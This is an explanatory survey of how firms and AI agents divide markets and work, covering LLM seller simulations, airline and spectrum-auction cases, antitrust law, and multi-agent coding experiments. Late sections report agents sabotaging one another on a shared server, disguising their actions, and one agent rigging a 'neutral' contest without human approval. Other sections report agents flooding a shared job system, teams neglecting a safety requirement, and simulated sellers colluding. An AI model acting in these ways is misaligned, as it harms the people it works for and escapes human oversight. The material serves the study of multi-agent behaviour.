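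In the two-model markets, DeepSeek firms earned more than Claude firms, Claude firms more than Gemini firms, and all three more than GPT firms. Lee reports the same order in the market with one firm from each model, but in the reported figures Claude (0.16) is slightly ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

Lee is more cautious about whether adding a leader makes the whole market more collusive. Replacing two of four DeepSeek firms with Gemini firms raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.73, well above the 0.48 expected from averaging the two single-model markets. However, none of the seven comparisons of this kind remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

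Each model's tendencies were in place before the experiment, and the experimenter chose which models to put together. The sellers therefore did not divide into roles by learning together, as the cleaners and pickers in Cleanup did. A newer model could behave differently, so the ranking may not last. Lee also used the cheapest models available, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

Deshpande and Jacobson found a similar split by firm size. In their markets with several LLM firms, the medium-sized and large firms held back production, which raised the market price. Some small firms produced at least as much as they would have in the competitive equilibrium and sold it at the higher price.

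## Real firms, auctions and the courts

Delta carries most of the passengers at its hub in Atlanta, and American carries most of those at its hub in Dallas. The two airlines may be avoiding competition with each other, but an airline can also serve its own hub more cheaply than a rival can. Researchers therefore need indirect ways to tell restraint from a cost advantage.

### Airlines that meet on many routes

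Airlines may avoid undercutting a rival on one route for fear that it will retaliate on others, a practice the industry called the "golden rule". If so, fares should be higher on routes where the competing airlines could retaliate on many other routes. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, found this pattern on the 1,000 largest routes between US cities.

They measured contact by counting the routes that each pair of airlines had in common, then averaging those counts over the pairs on a given route. Suppose airlines X and Y share 800 routes, X and Z share 200, and Y and Z share 50. A route that all three serve has an average contact of 350.

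The analysis includes a separate constant for each route to allow for cost differences, so lasting features of a route, such as its distance, cannot produce the result. But changes in costs or demand over time may affect both the fares and which airlines stay on the route.

*Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Ciliberto and Williams, 2012) repeated the test with fares from 2006 to 2008. The table shows how much fares rose in each version for the same increase in contact, roughly the difference between a low-contact and a high-contact route in the 1994 study.

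| Routes | How the researchers allowed for costs and demand | Change in fares |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 largest (1994 study) | A constant for each route | +5% |
| 1,000 largest (2006–2008) | A constant for each route | +3% |
| All 6,366 | A constant for each route | Negative |
| All except monopoly routes | A constant for each route | Less than +1% |
| All 6,366 | Airport gates | +6.5% |
| All except monopoly routes | Airport gates | +8.5% |

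The negative result comes from how the measure treats monopoly routes. A route with one airline has no pairs of airlines to average, so the measure sets its contact to zero, and monopoly routes tend to have high fares. Including them makes low contact appear to go with high fares.

Ciliberto and Williams used airport gates to separate the effect of contact between airlines on fares from the effects of changing costs and demand. An airline with many gates at both ends of a route is more likely to serve it, so gates help predict which airlines will meet there. Gate leases often last more than 20 years, and airlines cannot cancel them at will, so a temporary change in costs or demand should hardly affect who holds the gates. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on fares from the variation in contact that gates predicted.

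One weakness of this method is that an airline that controls many gates may be able to charge more simply because rivals cannot get in. Ciliberto and Williams controlled for hubs and for the size of each airline's network at the airport, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. They also had gate data for only one year, so they had to compare different routes without a separate constant for each route. The evidence that contact raises fares is fairly consistent once monopoly routes are excluded, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

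They also found that airlines with more contact charged fares that were closer together and steadier over time. In their most detailed model, pairs with little contact, such as Delta and Alaska, which met on 35 routes, did not cooperate on fares. Delta and US Airways, which met on 1,150, cooperated almost perfectly.

Researchers rarely observe what it costs an airline to carry one more passenger, so they estimate it from fares and an assumption about how airlines compete. When Ciliberto and Williams assumed ordinary price competition, their cost estimates were 40 percent higher than when they let cooperation vary with contact. A researcher who wrongly assumes competition will mistake some of the profit from collusion for cost.

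Airlines could keep fares high while sharing every route, however, so high fares don't show that they have divided territory. Bilotkach and Tabacco (2013), in *Multimarket Contact and Tacit Market Sharing Agreements*, looked directly for division on more than 8,300 airport pairs between 2003 and 2008. They expected an airline that respected its rivals' territory to limit its presence on their routes, though not necessarily to stay away. If more contact leads airlines to do this, routes should become more concentrated and have a higher HHI.

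They found this only on the less concentrated routes. On the more concentrated routes, more contact was associated with less concentration. Bilotkach and Tabacco suggest that airlines take small positions on their rivals' concentrated routes to increase contact, which helps them limit competition elsewhere.

The negative relationship may arise simply because their measure of contact rises when another airline joins a route, which usually makes the route less concentrated. They controlled for fixed differences between routes and used the size of airlines' networks to predict contact, but a large network can also help an airline win passengers. Their results are therefore weak evidence of an unspoken division on some routes, and are not evidence that US airlines have divided the country between them.

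### Ten blocks of German spectrum

In October 1999 the German telecommunications regulator auctioned ten blocks of radio spectrum to the country's four mobile phone companies. Bidding was open on all ten blocks at once, and a new bid on a block had to be at least 10 percent higher than the last. The auction ended after three rounds, though observers had expected it to take days.

| Round | Blocks 1–5 (million marks each) | Blocks 6–9 (million marks each) | Block 10 (million marks) |
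|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mannesmann, 36.36 | Mannesmann, 40.00 | Mannesmann, 56.00 |
| 2 | T-Mobil, 40.01 | No new bid | No new bid |
| 3 | No new bid | No new bid | No new bid |

Klemperer (2000), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, explains why Mannesmann bid 36.36 million marks. Raising that by 10 percent gives 39.996 million, almost exactly what Mannesmann had bid on each of blocks 6 to 9. (It bid the same price per megahertz on block 10, which was larger.) The bids amounted to a proposal that T-Mobil take the first five blocks at 40 million each and leave the rest to Mannesmann. T-Mobil did so. It paid about 200 million marks in total, and Mannesmann paid 216 million.

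A T-Mobil manager said that there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer" (translation given in Klemperer, 2002).

Mannesmann's uneven prices, rather than differences in cost or need, determined which blocks each company took. Nine of the ten blocks were the same size, all covered the whole country, and the regulator would decide only after the auction where in the spectrum each one lay. The companies therefore had no reason to prefer one half to the other, as with the two robots and their charging bays.

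The even split is easier to explain. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001, *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*) point out that the two companies each had about 40 percent of the mobile market and urgently needed more capacity. Their two smaller rivals had plenty to spare and dropped out early. Two bidders with equal needs would probably have won about half the spectrum each even if they had competed hard, but at a higher price.

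Grimm and colleagues argue that the low price did not require open or tacit collusion either. Suppose two bidders compete for four identical blocks, and each values its first block at 100, its second at 80, its third at 60 and its fourth at 40. If both keep bidding for every block worth more than its price, they stop at 60 per block with two blocks each, and the seller gets 240. If they split the blocks at 10 per block, each still gets two, but the seller gets only 40.

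Suppose the first bidder tries to take a third block by bidding 11. This leaves the second bidder with one block, and another is worth 80 to it. It therefore outbids the first bidder on one of that bidder's original blocks, which still costs only 10. Each bidder has two blocks again, but the first now pays more. The first bidder cannot secure a third block by continuing to raise its bids, because that block is worth only 60 to it and the second bidder will pay up to 80 for its second.

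One of the auction's rules helped preserve the split. A company that reduced the number of blocks it was bidding for could not increase it again, so by bidding on just five blocks in round 2, T-Mobil committed itself to leaving the other five alone. In a simplified model of the auction, Grimm and colleagues prove that splitting the blocks at a low price is the only outcome in which both bidders always act in their own interest.

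Klemperer, by contrast, calls such behavior tacit collusion and attributes the low prices to the threat of retaliation. A company that bids on its rival's blocks can expect the rival to bid on its blocks in return. Grimm and colleagues describe the same response, but as a bidder recovering its share. We can't tell from the bids which description is better, especially since neither company bid on the other's blocks and so neither had to respond. Grimm and colleagues had advised one of the bidders, which may have affected how readily they found an innocent explanation.

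A US auction provides clearer evidence of enforcement. In Klemperer's account, the telephone company U.S. West was competing with McLeod for license number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West then outbid McLeod in two places in Iowa, with bids of $313,378 and $62,378. Most bids were in round thousands, so McLeod could tell from the last three digits that it was being punished for bidding on Rochester, and it stopped competing for that license.

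Klemperer's preferred remedy is to change the auction so that each company submits one sealed bid per license and winners pay what they bid. Companies then can't use early rounds to signal or later ones to retaliate. Klemperer understood the German bidders' behavior to be "entirely legal".

### Telephone companies that stayed home

The leading US case on firms that stay out of each other's territory is the Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007). When the government broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, it left regional companies, each with a monopoly on local service in its own area. In 1996 Congress ended these monopolies and required the companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. Many people hoped the regional companies would enter one another's areas, but they mostly did not.

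Two customers, William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus, sued on behalf of local telephone and internet subscribers, alleging that the companies had agreed not to compete with one another and to keep smaller newcomers out. They had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they relied on the companies' failure to enter neighboring markets that looked attractive and on a remark by the head of one company, Qwest. He had said that a company might earn "a quick dollar" by moving into another's area, but that this would not make it right.

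The Court voted seven to two to throw the case out before the companies had to answer the allegations or hand over documents. It held that the complaint in such a case must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough.

The Court thought the companies' behavior had an obvious innocent explanation. They had always been monopolists, wanted to remain so, and knew that entering a neighbor's territory might lead the neighbor to enter theirs. They were therefore "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". The justices added that the complaint did not claim entry would have been more profitable than the companies' other opportunities. The complaint also described how badly the incumbents treated newcomers that tried to use their networks, which gave the companies a reason not to enter each other's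 territories.

An economist might well call this innocent explanation tacit collusion. The expectation of retaliation from a neighbor may enforce the division, as in the theory of multimarket contact, or each company may stay in its own territory out of habit. The Court did not need to decide which, because neither habit nor the expectation of retaliation is an agreement.

The Court also did not rule out that the companies had agreed. In dissent, Justice Stevens accepted that their behavior was consistent with independent choice, but wrote that it was just as consistent with the alleged conspiracy. He would have made the companies respond, for instance by having executives testify under oath.

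The majority also limited its reasoning to the industry's history. It wrote that a similar geographical division in a traditionally unregulated industry that firms can enter easily "could very well signify illegal agreement".

### Where the law draws the line

In the United States, agreeing with a competitor to divide customers or territory is illegal whether or not it raises prices. It can also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A firm that decides on its own to stay out of a rival's market generally acts lawfully, even if it expects the rival to do the same.

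The terms can be confusing. In American courts, a "tacit agreement" is a real agreement that the court infers from circumstances, such as a secret meeting followed by a sudden withdrawal from a market, and it is illegal. Tacit collusion in the economist's sense needs no agreement, so it is lawful.

European Union law makes much the same distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and lists sharing markets as an example. A concerted practice requires some coordination between firms, but not an agreement. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

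The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for taking part in a cartel. In June 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million for a cartel that, among other things, divided up national markets. If each company had avoided the countries where the other was strong without any contact, the result might have looked similar to customers, but the Commission would have had no cartel to punish.

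### When the decision-maker is an algorithm

There appears to be no documented case of deployed AI agents dividing a real market. People made the decisions in the airline, spectrum and telephone cases, and the evidence that LLM sellers can divide products comes from simulations such as those by Lin and colleagues.

If two real firms each used their own algorithm and ended up selling different products, existing law would probably treat them like the telephone companies. Customers who sued would need facts suggesting that the firms had agreed to divide the market. A court might be more suspicious of online sellers than it was of the former monopolists, because online sellers can often enter a new market easily. But the firms could cite the simulations as evidence that algorithms can divide a market without any agreement.

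Firms are still liable for an illegal agreement when software carries it out. Two poster sellers on Amazon's British site agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to implement the agreement, and in 2016 the UK's competition authority fined one of them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors likewise treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it. The case is harder when agents reach an understanding that their owners never asked for. If two sellers' agents exchanged messages about who would serve which customers, as Anthropic's simulated sellers began to do, a court would have to decide whether the firms themselves had agreed.

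Recent American measures mostly concern competitors that use the same pricing service. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would bar RealPage from basing those recommendations on competing landlords' current private data. A New York law from the same year covers software that combines information from several landlords. Both measures deal with rents and related terms and are not aimed at landlords who divide tenants or neighborhoods among themselves.

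California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, restricts the use of "common pricing algorithms" in all industries. These are algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices or commercial terms. The law bars firms from using one as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others into following its recommendations. Commercial terms include availability and output, so the law could apply to a shared program that steered firms toward different products or areas.

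The law would not apply to two sellers whose separate programs learned to divide the market. Even if both used the same language model, someone would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. The law does make cases under California's competition statute somewhat easier to bring. A complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

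### Judging the outcome instead of the agreement

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that looking for communication is the wrong way to regulate learning algorithms. An algorithm that learns from the market inevitably picks up useful information about its rivals. A rule against all such implicit communication would therefore ban learning, including learning that leads to competitive prices.

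They illustrate this with a learner that has three actions. Over 100 rounds, the actions pay as follows:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first 50 rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the last 50 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the learner has no "swap regret", which means that it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one action with another. Since it doesn't know when conditions will change, it has to choose action 1 throughout the first half, which earns a total of 25. In the second half it can use action 1 at most 25 more times, because any more would make its total from that action negative, and it would have done better using action 3 instead. It must use action 2 for the remaining rounds, of which there are at least 25.

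The learner's total is therefore at least 25, while no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. The learner did better because it used its experience to decide when to switch. Hartline and colleagues prove that the same can happen when conditions change because another learner is adapting at the same time, so each learner's behavior carries valuable information about the other's.

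They acknowledge that this is a worst-case construction, and it does not show that learners always inform each other in ways that matter. They also overstate the California and New York laws by describing them as complete bans on algorithms. But their main point holds for dividing products as well as for setting prices. If two agents can settle into a division by watching the market, a search for messages between them will find nothing.

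As an alternative, they suggest testing an algorithm's record for signs of collusion. Swap regret could also be used to test for division. In the earlier two-product example, a firm whose cost for its rival's product is 50 passes up 200 every round by staying out, so its regret over 100 rounds is 20,000. If its cost is 70, entry would earn nothing, so it has no regret. The calculation holds the rival's past output fixed, so a firm cannot excuse its absence by saying it feared retaliation.

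This would catch divisions that the law now misses, but it could also catch firms that have done nothing wrong. A real firm may have missed an opportunity, as most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulated sellers did, or it may have better uses for its money. In *Twombly* the Supreme Court, quoting a legal treatise, noted that no firm enters every market that an outsider might consider profitable. It also warned that if resisting new competitors in parallel were enough to imply a conspiracy, customers could bring a case against almost any group of competing businesses.

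A test for market division would be harder to run than a test for high prices. A firm that has never made a product has no record of what it would cost to make, so an auditor would have to estimate that cost, and the verdict would depend on the estimate. If the firm failed the test, the regulator would have to order it into a market it had chosen to stay out of.

Hartline and colleagues also recommend a safe harbor for algorithms that pass such tests, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of services that pool competitors' private data. That scrutiny would fit existing law more easily, because the shared vendor or service is a link between the firms that regulators can investigate. Two sellers with separate programs, each using only public prices and its own sales, have no such link.

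## AI agents working side by side on shared software

AI agents already divide work among themselves on software projects. Researchers and companies put dozens or even hundreds of them to work on one codebase, often without telling them which part to take. Most of these agents can message each other, unlike the sellers in most of the simulated markets, so they could agree on a division. But they still have to work out who does what, and whether anyone looks after the parts nobody picks.

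### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

In the article on its pricing game, Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), the same prompt and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

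Nobody assigned the agents to particular projects or methods, but they built their own tools and came to specialize in different kinds of flaws. The forum probably helped these identical copies choose different work, because each agent could read what others had already taken on.

This swarm found 266 flaws using Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, and 41 using Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic compared the swarm with a simpler method in which agents worked alone, each searching an assigned section of the code. Those agents found 21 flaws using Mythos Preview.

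The swarm had two large advantages, however. It used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. It could also search anywhere, while the separate agents had instructions to focus on each project's core directories. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories.

The swarm found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found 3.2. If only flaws in the core directories count, the swarm's figure falls to about 4.9, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that measure. Much of the swarm's success may therefore have come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Agents working alone might have done much better with the same freedom.

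The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Agents that choose their own targets can evidently miss flaws that agents with assigned targets would find.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both methods missed. The swarm found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws, or 57 percent. It found about 133 flaws in the core directories. If that was also 57 percent of the total, those directories had about 233 flaws, and the two searches together missed about 90. The true number is probably higher, because both searches would tend to find the easy flaws. The swarm was also still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate.

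Anthropic concludes that self-organized and assigned agents complement each other. But two runs of the same method might also have found mostly different flaws, so the small overlap doesn't show that the two methods are good at finding different kinds of flaws.

### Files as territory

Agents looking for flaws don't depend much on each other, because if one agent misses a flaw, it doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also tried a job whose parts have to fit together, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a web-based text fantasy game.

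Programmers on a shared project usually each work on a separate version of the code, called a branch. They then open a pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the main version. If someone else has changed the same lines in the meantime, the changes conflict and someone has to reconcile them.

Agents running the oldest models Anthropic tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files as one another but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files to a noticeable extent and merged most of its work.

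Anthropic measures this with a code-sharing score. For one agent and one file, the score is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across its files, with more weight on files of which it wrote a larger proportion. Suppose an agent wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another. Its scores for the two files are 0.1 and 0.9, and its overall score is

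(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A simple average would give 0.5 and make the agent look much more collaborative than it was. An agent that shares no files scores 0, and two agents that each write half of every file both score 0.5. The median agent's score was fairly low for every model, so Sonnet 5's was high only relative to the other models'.

Agents that keep to their own files have a kind of territory. An agent that edits someone else's file mostly harms its own work, because its changes may conflict with others and never reach the main version. This division therefore needs no enforcement, as with the robots and their charging bays. It may not need an agreement either, since an agent can avoid conflicts by putting its work in new files.

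*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), a study of real projects, found that agents working in parallel often created rival versions of the same new file. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, found that in 79 of 167 conflicts between agents' changes, the agents had edited different files.

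This second result probably isn't evidence that separate files fail to prevent conflicts. The test compared each agent's version of the project with an older common version, so it could also pick up changes the agents had not made. Subramanian and colleagues were able to isolate the agents' own changes in 48 of the 79 cases, and all 48 then merged cleanly.

The games in Anthropic's experiment were bad whichever model built them. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Prescribing teams or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The experiment shows that models divide code differently, but not which way produces better software.

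### The joins between the parts

Silos are efficient when the parts of a project hardly depend on each other, because agents don't have to wait for one another, explain their work or repair conflicts. When the parts have to fit together, each agent may check its own part while nobody checks that the parts work together. The number of pairs that might have to fit grows from 45 with ten parts to 3,160 with 80, although most pairs in a real program never interact.

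Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested this with pairs of agents that had separate requests for the same software. In some tasks, the two pieces of code had to work together. For example, one agent might write a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a table of labeled entries. The two pieces would merge without conflict, but the program wouldn't work.

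A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded in 86 percent of these tasks, while two agents that didn't know about each other succeeded in 57 percent. Across the versions of the experiment where agents worked at the same time, 53 percent of failures involved changes that merged cleanly but didn't work together, so counting merge conflicts alone would have missed them.

In other tasks, both requests required changes to the same piece of code, so the agents could not work on separate parts. One agent with both requests succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for two agents that didn't know about each other. Telling each agent that the other existed raised this to 26 percent, but the increase could have been due to chance. Letting the agents message each other didn't do much better, partly because they left about a third of the messages unread and usually read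 the rest after they had started editing.

The agents did much better when each could also see the other's request, succeeding 56 percent of the time. In 85 percent of those conversations, they named one agent as the owner of the disputed code. Pairs that did so succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the others. Some of this difference may be because ownership is easier to settle in easier tasks. In 15 percent of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which would not be practical on a project with hundreds of agents.

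*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some agents divided the code explicitly, down to ranges of lines. Letting agents talk reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not make the finished code work more often. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. The paper calls the first kind of agreement spatial and the second semantic.

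Agents in large groups sometimes take on the job of combining other agents' work. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had up to 1,024 agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours. The agents had the same prompt apart from an ID number, and they chose their own tasks, posted claims and could message one another. With 8 agents, one gave up the part of its task that overlapped with another's. With 128, agents began choosing reviewers for their relevant experience and handing their work to others to merge. With 1,024, several agents served as integrators who merged the others' work, so no single integrator was indispensable.

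On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the share of tests passed rose from 34 percent with one agent to 51 percent with 128 and 55 percent with 1,024. The last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points. Zhan and colleagues describe the new roles with examples from the agents' logs but did not count how common the roles were, so it is hard to say how much the integrators contributed.

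### Work that no one owns

Some of the most important work on a project doesn't belong to any one part of it. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor, describes an attempt to build a web browser with many agents of equal rank. The agents chose their own tasks and could see what the others were doing in a shared file. To avoid conflict, they made small, safe changes, and none of them took on the large problems or the project as a whole. Giving one agent responsibility for carrying out the plan resolved many of these issues. This is a company's account of its own trials, not a controlled experiment.

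Safety can also be neglected when agents divide a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave each part to a coding agent. The manager imposed this division, but the coders were in much the same position as agents that divide a job themselves, since each had its own part and none was responsible for the whole.

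In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients, or half the cases at best. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss for the sake of the budget.

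With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a social psychology term for each member of a group leaving it to the others to act. They had a model read the agents' logs for signs of it. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing cases, and to try to fix it if they noticed.

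Across all five models, programs written by single agents caught a share of the cases 24 percentage points higher than programs written by teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not control them, so the adjustment can't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

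The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points, which made up for the loss from working in a team. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the gain was 32 points. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the coders review one another's work.

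A second task, building a news recommender, gave weaker support. Teams scored 12 points lower than single agents at keeping out misinformation. A safety lead alone made no clear difference, but a lead and a document together recovered about 8.5 points. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for little of the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in this one, so an operator can't predict from one task how a team will behave in another. All the models were Anthropic's.

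### When every agent makes the same choice

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, all the agents started at the same moment, and 18 of 30 gave their branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This suggests that most of them had decided to start with the same part of the game. Similarly, when Anthropic asked a swarm to build anything impressive, more than half the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could talk to each other.

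Telling the agents that they are copies may not be enough to prevent this. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded models for giving different answers, many correctly explained that they should choose something obscure. But two copies can reach the same obscure answer by the same reasoning, and telling them that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average. It helped to have each model list many answers and pick one at random, or to increase the randomness of the models' output, though people were still better at giving different answers.

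The task can also supply the differences. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes 16 agents that built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, with no agent in charge. An agent claimed a task by creating a file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the system that stored the code made the second agent choose again.

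This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was effectively a single task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and only the rest with the agents' compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs. The random choice of files broke the symmetry, much as a little private noise did for the players in Trinh and Combes's simulations.

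Claiming tasks can prevent a lot of duplication. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that a shared record of claims cut the proportion of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78 percent to zero. But claims can also slow agents down. Lin's agents had to lock their shared file before changing it, and they often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents ended up working at the pace of one to three.

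Identical agents can also overwhelm a resource they share. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without any other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The agents' similarity only partly explains that flood of requests. If asking again takes almost no effort and may get an agent's job in first, the agent has a reason to keep asking whatever the others are like. The "bully" in Cigler and Faltings's radio game, which keeps transmitting until everyone else gives up, has the same incentive. It is also unclear how much the flood reduced the number of jobs run. The system accepted 117, but Anthropic doesn't say how many it could have run if the agents had taken turns.

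Copies of the same model can all make the same mistake at once, which is a safety concern. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly choose between roads that get slower as they fill up. Adding a warning to the daily broadcast made agents built on one model crowd onto a single road, even though an agent could have gained by switching. If many people rely on the same model to choose a route, a supplier or an investment, one misleading message could send them all the same way. Copies that check one another's work may also miss an error because they share the weakness that caused it.

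### Three agents and one server

In Anthropic's most hostile experiment, three copies of a model had access to a server that ran a Python program. Each had instructions to convert the program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The program could end up in only one language, so dividing the files or tasks could not have satisfied all three. Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use.

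Each agent soon found that others were undoing its work and assumed this was deliberate. Copies of every model tested resorted to sabotage. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours at a time, and recorded how each run ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
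- by passivity, when all but one refused to continue
- by truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
- without a settlement

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 makes it look gentler than it was, because some of its truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. Mythos Preview sometimes did the same. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner.

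These agents started at the same time, so none of them could claim the server by arriving first, as an owner can in Maynard Smith's hawk-dove game. They also lost little except time by fighting, so they had less reason to back down than an animal that risks injury.

In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their instructions. The contest ended the fighting, but no human had approved this way of settling the conflict.

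When agents settle a conflict by force, the winner is the one that locks the others out most effectively, regardless of whose instructions matter most. Someone who checked the server afterward would find one agent working undisturbed, as they would if the others had agreed to work elsewhere. Tighter limits on what each agent can do to a shared server would prevent many of these lockouts, but a person would still have to choose the language.

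## Tests of what keeps a division in place

Suppose one firm sells only product A and another sells only product B. Their prices and market shares don't show why neither makes the other's product. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Ability:** each firm is simply better at its own part, for instance because it makes that product more cheaply.
- **Crowding:** each firm could do well with either product, but earns little where the other is already selling.
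- **Habit:** each firm keeps doing what has worked and never tries the other product.
- **Deterrence:** each firm would gain from entering at first, but its rival would then make it lose more.

The explanations predict different things if one agent trespasses on the other's part.

| Explanation | Trespasser's gain before the owner responds | Owner's response | A further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | None, or a loss | None needed | Swap the agents' costs or skills, and they should swap parts |
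| Crowding | None, or a loss | None needed | Remove the owner, and the other agent should move in |
| Habit | A gain | Too weak to cancel the gain | Remove the owner, and the other agent should still stay away |
| Deterrence | A gain | Strong enough to cancel the gain | Make only the current round count, and the agent should trespass |

More than one explanation can apply at once. A firm's higher costs may remove most of the gain from entering a rival's market, and the rival's expected response may outweigh the rest. An agent may also stay away because it learned from an earlier partner to expect a response that its current neighbor would never make. Trespassing would then benefit the agent, as it would if the agent had stayed away out of habit.

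### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu designed their audit for pricing and trading, but it could also test a division of territory. It has four steps:

1. Save a running market, including the agents' records, their notes and the random numbers that will affect their later choices.
2. Copy it, and in the copy replace one agent's choice for a single round, for instance with a 10 percent price cut.
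3. Let the original and the copy run for several more rounds.
4. Compare the rival's behavior in the two versions, and the total profit of the agent that cheated.

Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81, and in the copy one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still 1.81 in the original, its response is 1, meaning it fully matched the cut. The shared random numbers keep the two versions alike until the forced cut. When Tran and Yu made copies without forcing any change, models run on the researchers' own servers gave the same answer in both versions in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so in 23 to 45 percent, which makes those results noisier but does not bias them.

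A seller that cares only about its profit this round will also lower its price when a rival does, usually by 0.3 to 0.4 times the rival's cut, so a response above zero doesn't prove punishment. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that it is unclear whether such a competitive response counts as punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response larger than this baseline and check that cheating did not increase the cheater's profit.

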